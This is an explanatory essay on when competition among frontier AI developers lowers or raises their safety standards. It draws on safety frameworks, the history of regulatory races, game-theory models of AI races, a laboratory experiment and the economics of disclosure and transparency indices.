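# When safety standards among competing AI developers fall and when they rise

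## What are AI developers' safety standards, and what counts as a fall or a rise?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety rules. They choose which dangers to test for, how closely to guard a model against theft and misuse, what to forbid customers from doing, and how long to wait before a release. They also compete for customers, capital and government contracts, and when a rule delays one company or reduces its sales, a rival can gain by not adopting it. Economists and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether this kind of competition lowers standards or can raise them. The argument about AI soon becomes confused unless both sides agree on which standard changed and who changed it.

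A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on request. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a joint safety commitment with the White House in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, identifies the companies it covers by the computing power used to train their models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the definition includes any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, and large developers are a separate category. A company can therefore be a frontier developer without having made any safety commitments. The Chinese developers Alibaba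 and DeepSeek had neither published a safety policy nor signed the main international pledge to do so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field for the research group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve developers had a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

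The core of a framework is a promise about what the developer will do if one of its models crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold and tests its models against it.

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a fairly clear example of a safety standard. A model counts as "High" if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one, even if it has no plans to release it. According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), the rule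 for Critical models led OpenAI to pause its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

Not every framework has all the parts. METR found that all twelve had safeguards against misuse of a released model and a procedure for changing the framework. Eleven had measures to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed whether the tests draw out everything a model can do, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

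Counting headings gives developers too much credit, though. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. (SaferAI had also helped to write the third-place framework, from the Emirati company G42.) The criteria were deliberately strict, and the scores cover only what companies had written down. Scores were low partly because most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word.

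A usage restriction is a contract term or built-in limit that forbids customers certain uses of a model, which can include legal uses that the model handles well. Unlike a framework, which deals with what a model could do in the wrong hands and which the developer can rewrite alone, a usage restriction deals with what a particular customer may do, and the customer can bargain over it. The most a customer can demand is an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own restrictions.

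California also puts a developer's use restrictions and its safety framework in separate documents. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use". On a plain reading, "generally applicable" excludes restrictions that a developer negotiates with one large customer, so the restrictions most exposed to pressure may also be the hardest to see.

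### Four standards that can move separately

When people say that a developer has "lowered its standards", they may be referring to its written commitment, its practice, its limits on use or its speed. All four matter because they affect the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. But any one of them can change without the others.

One kind of safety standard is a developer's written commitment. xAI put specific capability thresholds in the draft of its framework but removed them from the final version, which it published in August 2025. It had already released its model Grok 4 in July, and Stelling and colleagues note that the model's abilities in cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. When METR compared frameworks that December, it still listed xAI among the nine developers with thresholds, which suggests that counting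 such developers can easily miss this kind of change.

A developer's safety practices can get worse without any change to its written framework. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A company may also do more privately than it promises publicly, perhaps because a detailed promise creates legal exposure, and someone who read only its framework would underrate it.

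The clearest case of a developer's limits on use diverging from its other safety standards comes from Anthropic. In February 2026, according to Voss, the company downgraded its Responsible Scaling Policy under competitive pressure. Around the same time, the Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing to allow its technology to be used in autonomous weapons. Someone tracking only the policy would have recorded a fall in standards that month, even though Anthropic kept its usage restrictions despite the blacklisting. If it had given in, its limits on use would have loosened without any change to the policy.

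Speed differs from the others because a company can change it without changing any rule. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. By itself, the pause changes only when models are released. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally, which is why frameworks treat a halt to deployment and a halt to development as separate commitments.

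### Erosion, unravelling and the upward ratchet

Erosion is the weakening or removal of a single developer's safety commitment, on paper or in practice. Erosion on paper is, in principle, simple to check by comparing two dated versions of the commitment. METR's *Published company policies* makes this possible for Anthropic by archiving nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them from between February and May 2026.

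Comparing versions still takes judgement. A developer may drop a test because it turned out to be useless, which is learning even if it looks like a fall in standards from outside. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker or less specific, but they add that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat without change logs and stated reasons. It would help if developers said how much risk they are prepared to accept, because outsiders could then compare later versions with a fixed level, but all twelve developers scored below 25% on this.

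Unravelling is a chain in which one developer's lower standard leads others to lower theirs. This is a much stronger claim than erosion, but people often make it with evidence only of erosion. In July 2026 a third-party review concluded that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That is erosion at several companies, but calling it unravelling would require knowing who moved first, whether rivals followed, and whether they did so because of the first move. Companies that weaken their rules in the same year may all be reacting to a new government, a large customer, or the same discovery that a test doesn't work.

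A competitor clause makes a developer's safety commitment depend on what rival developers do, for instance by letting the developer relax a safeguard if a rival has released a similar model without it. Such a clause makes the link between competition and safety standards easier to trace, because it states in advance how a rival's actions could change the developer's standards. Several of the twelve developers measure risk relative to competitors in their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

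An upward ratchet is a rise in standards that spreads to rivals and stays after the pressure that caused it has gone. The practice of publishing a safety framework at all may be an example. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve developers had done so by the end of 2025. The practice therefore spread, though six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published nothing when Stelling and colleagues checked. Whether it would last without pressure cannot yet be known, because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

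### Races among governments and races among firms

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. In 1933 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a Florida tax on chain stores. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and in his opinion he described how states had loosened their rules on corporations to attract companies. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote (FindLaw).

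His main example meets the tests for unravelling better than most modern ones. New Jersey moved first, with laws of 1888 and 1893 that gave corporations a general power to own stock in one another. Companies began to leave New York, which abolished its ceiling on a corporation's capital in 1890. Two years later, New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, saying openly that the company would incorporate in New Jersey without the concessions in it. New York revised its law again later that year, and once more in 1901. The dates and order of these changes are known, and New York's motive for following is on record. The looser rules also persisted elsewhere after New Jersey tightened its law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. The other states did not tighten theirs, and Delaware, which had copied the earlier New Jersey model, took over the business.

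William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, popularized the modern phrase "race to the bottom", which Brandeis did not use. In the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974, Cary described a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware and proposed federal minimum standards to stop it. Defenders of Delaware replied that investors pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, so states compete to offer good ones. Competition that pushes standards up in this way is called a race to the top.

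Both sides were writing about governments, as was most of the older literature. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed that literature across labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. They set two conditions for a race: firms must move across borders in response to regulatory differences, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold. Jurisdictions mostly stay different because their internal politics differ, and where rules do converge, the usual cause is deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

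This finding does not carry over directly to AI developers, because they compete as firms rather than as governments, but its two conditions have counterparts. Customers must switch between developers because of differences in safety standards, or in the price, speed and permissiveness that go with them, and developers must take that switching into account when they set their standards. The first condition may be easier to meet among firms, since changing a software supplier usually takes less effort than moving a factory. Firms also lack some of the things that keep a government's standards stable. They have no voters who want clean air, and they can change their practices in private, whereas a legislature has to pass a law. However, a government can impose one rule on all the firms competing in its territory at once, while governments mostly have no such authority above them. The warning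 about imitation applies to firms as well as governments, so a developer that copies a rival's weaker framework because it finds the reasoning persuasive does not count as racing.

The two kinds of race can also happen at the same time, as when a government keeps its AI rules light to stop developers from leaving while those developers compete with one another.

Procurement, which is buying by governments or large organisations under formal rules and contract terms, can raise or lower safety standards. A hospital group may refuse to sign without evidence of testing, while a defence ministry may refuse to sign unless the developer removes its usage restrictions. The ministry could also ask for stricter protection of the model's weights, so the same contract could lower one of the four standards and raise another. The US government pushed in both directions in 2026. The Pentagon punished Anthropic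 for a limit on use. The White House, acting as a convener rather than a buyer, got six companies, including Anthropic, to sign up to independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reports.

One buyer's demand can also affect goods sold to other buyers. This effect, called spillover, depends on divisibility, which is how easily a producer can sell versions with different standards to different customers. Contract terms are extremely divisible, since a developer can waive a term for one customer and keep it for all the others. Safeguards trained into a model are less divisible because a second version requires more training and another round of tests.

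## Why would a developer cut safety because its rivals do, and when would it hold back?

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10. If they release at the same time, they earn 5 each. Either can skip some safety testing, and if only one does, it releases first and earns 9, while the other earns 1. Each developer that skips testing also adds an independent chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' income. The table gives A's expected income when that chance is 20% and when it is 50%.

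| What the developers do | A's income if each cut adds a 20% risk | A's income if each cut adds a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep testing | 5 | 5 |
| A cuts, B keeps testing | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| A keeps testing, B cuts | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both cut | 3.2 | 1.25 |

At a 20% risk, A does better by cutting testing, whatever B does. A earns 7.2 instead of 5 if B keeps testing, and 3.2 instead of 0.8 if B cuts. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut and earn 3.2 each, though each would earn 5 if both kept testing.

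At a 50% risk, A should still cut if B cuts, but if B keeps testing, A does better to keep testing too (5 against 4.5). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it can settle with both developers testing or both cutting. With these numbers, A should keep testing only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same.

The two columns differ only in the level of danger, with the same market and the same motives for developers. At a risk of about 44%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and above 80% a developer should keep testing even if its rival cuts. More danger can therefore make selfish companies more careful, as long as the disaster would hit them too and they know how likely it is.

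The remedies also differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, a believable promise from B not to cut safety doesn't help, because A gains by cutting it anyway. Something such as a fine has to change the payoffs. In an assurance game, the promise can be enough, and a competitor clause, which ties one developer's safeguards to its rivals', makes more sense.

It is hard to say which game AI developers are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but nobody has measured the payoffs. Public statements don't settle the question either, because players in both games would rather that everyone held back than that everyone raced. In January 2026, for example, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused (Fudenberg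 and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026), which is consistent with either game.

### The first versions of the argument for AI

The AI version of this argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, so e measures the enmity between teams.

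When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, one of n teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/µ if it trims its safety by a small amount ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, but the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en). With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose total safety (s = 1), but five teams choose s = 0.4 and so run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the five teams' risk to 20%.

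More surprisingly, information makes things worse. For two teams with the same µ and e, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows its own capability, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak makes up for it by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. (There are exceptions: when capability matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than partial information.)

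This result depends on each team choosing only once. No team can watch a rival cut corners and respond, so a team can use information only to judge how much safety it needs to give up to win.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that if one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to spend less too. They called this a collective action problem, deliberately loosening the standard definition, which requires that each party gain by defecting regardless of what the others do. Their definition requires only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so it covers both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which trust has failed.

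They listed five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to entries in the table above. It helps if the developers do well when both hold back (the 5) and badly when both cut safety (the 3.2 or 1.25), and if a developer gains little by cutting safety alone (the 7.2 or 4.5) and loses little by holding back alone (the 0.8 or 0.5). The fifth is trust, which in the assurance game means A's estimate of the chance that B will keep testing.

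Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety spending. Companies can do that and still compete on everything else.

Askell and colleagues were open about their weakest assumption, that being first is worth a lot. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and from how the market and regulators react, and some studies of other markets find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to cut safety for speed. A company also has less reason to cut safety the further ahead it is. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

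### When two firms can watch each other

Developers release models every few months and follow one another closely, so treating their behavior as a single choice describes them poorly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end profits for both.

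A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

In this example, the firms start level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant h. If both pace, meaning they move along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at g(a − b) without risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) times its current profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but a disaster can end them at any time, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h) times its current profit. The table uses r = 0.2, a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic. It also shows which kinds of behaviour are an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy.

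| Hazard h | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.67 | 8.33 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

Comparing the two values is not enough to predict what the firms will do. At a hazard of 0.10, each firm would be a third better off if both paced, yet racing is still an equilibrium. Pacing becomes possible where the two values are equal, at h = (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.05 here, but racing remains an equilibrium until h passes (1 − g)a, or 0.15 here.

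The two cutoffs differ because of b. When both firms slow down from 1 to g, each loses (1 − g)a of growth from its own capability but gets (1 − g)b back because its rival is slower too. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)a.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Below the lower one, both earn more if both race than if both slow down, so they have nothing to agree on and aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The people who would want them to slow down are those who would bear losses the firms don't count. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about anyone else's losses.

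The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the higher cutoff, firms starting level at the threshold can keep pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing. Both firms pace, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. This result is fairly hopeful, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, and the same firms could just as well be stuck in a race.

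Faster safety progress helps, because if g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.10 only pacing is left. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing the hazard in the meantime. An agreement to slow down therefore benefits the firms more if they make it before the gap opens up.

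The model covers only speed, one of the standards a developer can lower. Its threshold rises at the same rate however much the firms spend on safety, so firms in the model can't cut testing or weaken a safeguard. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real developers know neither, and one that believes the hazard is 0.02 will race even if the true hazard is 0.20.

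### Hidden progress and the problem of stopping first

The threat of a race deters a firm from speeding up only if its rival would notice. Developers have AI systems internally before they release them, and in a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A firm can then race unnoticed for the whole lag and build a lead that its rival never closes.

Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers as before, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 4 units of time at a hazard of 0.10 and about 0.7 at a hazard of 0.06. If the unit is a year, the shorter lag is about eight months. When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

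Pausing releases differs from pacing because a developer can meanwhile keep training models, as Anthropic's pause of November 2026 would allow. The lag between training and release then grows, and rivals have less reason to trust the developer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest instead letting outside evaluators such as METR see internal models before release.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops advancing its technology can never start again. It also assumes that the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival were standing still, because it knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too.

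If one firm stops and its rival hasn't heard yet, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the hazard remains. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In one worked example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. Faster news can guarantee that both firms eventually stop, but each would still rather stop second, so they may continue for too long.

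Distrust is more harmful than delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would in fact gladly stop together. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.

Faster news about a rival's actions can make it harder for firms to stop racing. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being reasonable. The firms can still stop together if the average delay in the news is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped, so neither stops and the race never ends. Below about 0.56 units, a firm does better to stop first and rely on its rival to respond quickly.

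Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities raises the risk, but Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that information about a rival's behaviour lowers it. These results are compatible because a team that knows how strong its rival is can judge how hard it has to race, while a firm that sees what its rival does can make its own restraint depend on that behaviour. A disclosure rule for AI developers would probably reveal some of both kinds of information.

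The assumption that stopping is permanent doesn't fit AI developers well, since they can restart a training run whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the option to restart could help firms stop earlier, because each could threaten to resume, but that similar threats could also push a race further. They also consider a risk that remains after everyone has stopped. If that risk is high but steady, it no longer restrains anyone, because firms face it whether or not they stop. They have a reason to stop only if the risk is growing, and that reason is weaker where the risk is already high, because they have less future profit to protect.

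### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

These models show when firms race but not how much faster racing makes them go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the difference for what the paper calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

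When the labs race, they devote 50% to capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts the share for capability research to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. A milder rule that can delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

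However, the 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The model produces the 69 months and an explanation of why the labs don't slow down by themselves.

In that account, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by enough. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets getting the money later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again offset the later money, and another 0.5 arise because the lab counts only the third of the hazard from its own speed that it bears itself, ignoring the rest, which falls on the other two labs. The remaining 7.5 make up for its lower odds of winning the prize.

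The resulting risk is harder to divide between the contest and the shared hazard, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the labs first have to count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, so on average the shared hazard then matters more than the contest. Whether a policy should focus on the prize or on liability for harm therefore depends partly on how dangerous the technology is.

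If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan presents this as a small effect, and it is small compared with the common rule. But the careful lab is a third of the industry, so it achieves nearly its proportional share of the reduction. Its rivals also slow down a little rather than speed up to fill the gap, though they might speed up if the prize were smaller.

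Rules that cover only safety spending also lose some of their effect. If every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

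All these figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, labs wouldn't settle on a 50% research share however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, below that limit, but the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so a higher figure is reasonable here. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule wouldn't slow them down. Gan also leaves out income from customers during the race, holds each lab's research share constant, and ignores the losses of everyone outside the industry.

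### What people do in an experimental race

Firms may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

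Both of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The prize may explain the first failure, because even the smallest lead wins all 100 points, and getting that lead matters much more than the maximum risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe choice to win, and even in the 90% group that choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that choice can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for one who always plays Safe and ties.

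The findings that gave the paper its title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. If developers respond the same way, one developer's lower standard could lead others to lower theirs in turn.

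The evidence that falling behind leads players to cut safety is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to play it again.

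The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the risky choices, because every participant had a rival. An Unsafe player could ruin only their own result, whereas in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh the firms share the danger. A single round was not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players earned 2 points each while two Safe players earned 1 each. A follow-up in August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as the players and found that they used more extreme strategies than people do.

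The models and the experiment leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product. Askell and colleagues argued that buyers will reward companies for making products safer if they can tell how safe a product is, but that buyers of AI mostly can't.

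## Can customers reward safety that they cannot see?

Suppose five developers each sell one AI product, and the products differ only in how safe they are. A customer who could see the difference would pay 20 for the least safe product and 40, 60, 80 and 100 for the others, in order of increasing safety. Each product costs its developer 80% of that amount to supply, or from 16 to 80. If customers could see how safe the products were, all five would sell, and the total value to customers would exceed the total cost to developers by 60.

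Now suppose customers know this range of values but can't tell which product is which. They will pay no more than the average, 60, which doesn't cover the costs of the two safest developers, so those two withdraw. Customers can work this out, so they lower their offer, and more developers leave.

| Values of the products on sale | What customers will pay | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The developers of the 80 and the 100 (costs 64 and 80) |
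| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The developer of the 60 (cost 48) |
| 20, 40 | 30 | The developer of the 40 (cost 32) |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Only the least safe product is left, and the total gain has shrunk from 60 to 4, even though customers would have paid more for the safer products than they cost to supply. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described this process using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one).

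A used car's quality is mostly fixed by the time its owner sells it, whereas a developer decides how much to spend on safety. So a developer in this position is more likely to stay in the market and cut the safety that customers can't see. The developer of the 100 could reduce its costs from 80 to 16 and charge the same price until customers caught on.

So far, careful AI developers have not had to leave the market. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework their highest score, and Anthropic is also one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This is probably because customers can see what a model can do and choose it for that. A developer with a very capable model can afford to spend money on safety that its customers never notice, but a rival with an equally capable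 model could spend less on safety, charge the same price and keep the savings.

Akerlof also discussed institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees and brand names. A guarantee makes the seller pay for a bad product, and a brand gives the seller a reputation to lose. Both depend on the buyer eventually finding out how good the product was. They work when a model keeps making mistakes in a customer's accounts, but they work badly for a rare catastrophe, which most customers will never observe and which could leave the developer unable to pay.

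### When silence gives the seller away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, reached the opposite prediction by assuming that sellers can prove their quality. In the example, if all five developers stay silent, each can charge 60, so the developer whose product is worth 100 gains by proving how safe it is. The other four products are then worth 50 on average, so the developer whose product is worth 80 gains by doing the same. This lowers the average to 40, so the developer with the product worth 60 discloses, and then to 30, so the developer with the product worth 40 discloses too. The last developer gains nothing by proving how safe its product is, and customers infer from its silence that the product is worth 20.

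This is disclosure unravelling. All five products sell at their full value and the total gain is back at 60, without any law that requires disclosure. The result needs four things:

- Proof must be cheap. If it costs 10, the three safest developers still gain by paying for it, but the developer of the 40 would keep only 30, less than its cost of 32, and drops out. If proof costs more than 20, nobody can afford it and the market collapses as before.
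- Proof must be hard to fake. If the developer of the 20 can make the same claims as the developer of the 100, customers learn nothing from either.
- Developers must know how safe their own products are, and customers must know that they know. Otherwise silence may only mean that a developer has no idea.
- Customers must expect the worst from silence. If they go on paying 60 for any product without proof, only the developers of the 80 and the 100 gain by disclosing. The other three products sell for 60 although they are worth 40 on average, and the least safe developer makes a profit of 44 instead of 4.

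*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how people interpret silence. In its laboratory game, a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible strategy.

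Receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that people can learn to interpret silence if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. A company that buys an unreliable model will get feedback within weeks, but it will get almost none on whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Corporate buyers also have lawyers and purchasing departments, which may make them more suspicious than participants in an experiment, but they still have to know what to ask.

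### How much do AI developers disclose?

The best long-run measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. They check what each company has made public on 100 points, covering how it built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The newest edition is from December 2025.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
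|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team compiled the other six |

The averages rose and then collapsed, but the method changed both times, so these swings may not reflect changes in transparency. In 2024 the list of 100 points stayed the same, but companies could disclose new information in their reports, and they did so on an average of 16.6 points each. In 2025 the team rewrote the list and began scoring Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

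Scores fell from 2024 to 2025 by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta, 14 for OpenAI and 5 for Anthropic. Some of this drop may come from the new list, but some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts, which is a clearer sign of decline. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024. At least some of the gains of 2024 therefore did not last.

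Disclosure shows little sign of unravelling either. IBM scored 95 and disclosed six things that no other company did, yet the larger developers didn't follow. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each and, according to Stanford HAI, shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. If customers assumed the worst about companies that disclose nothing, this silence would lose both companies a lot of money.

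Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more than the rest. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they took the top three places and on average scored about five times as high as other companies on disclosing data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may be asking harder questions. But the top three also wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored considerably higher, so the effort they put into reporting explains part of the gap.

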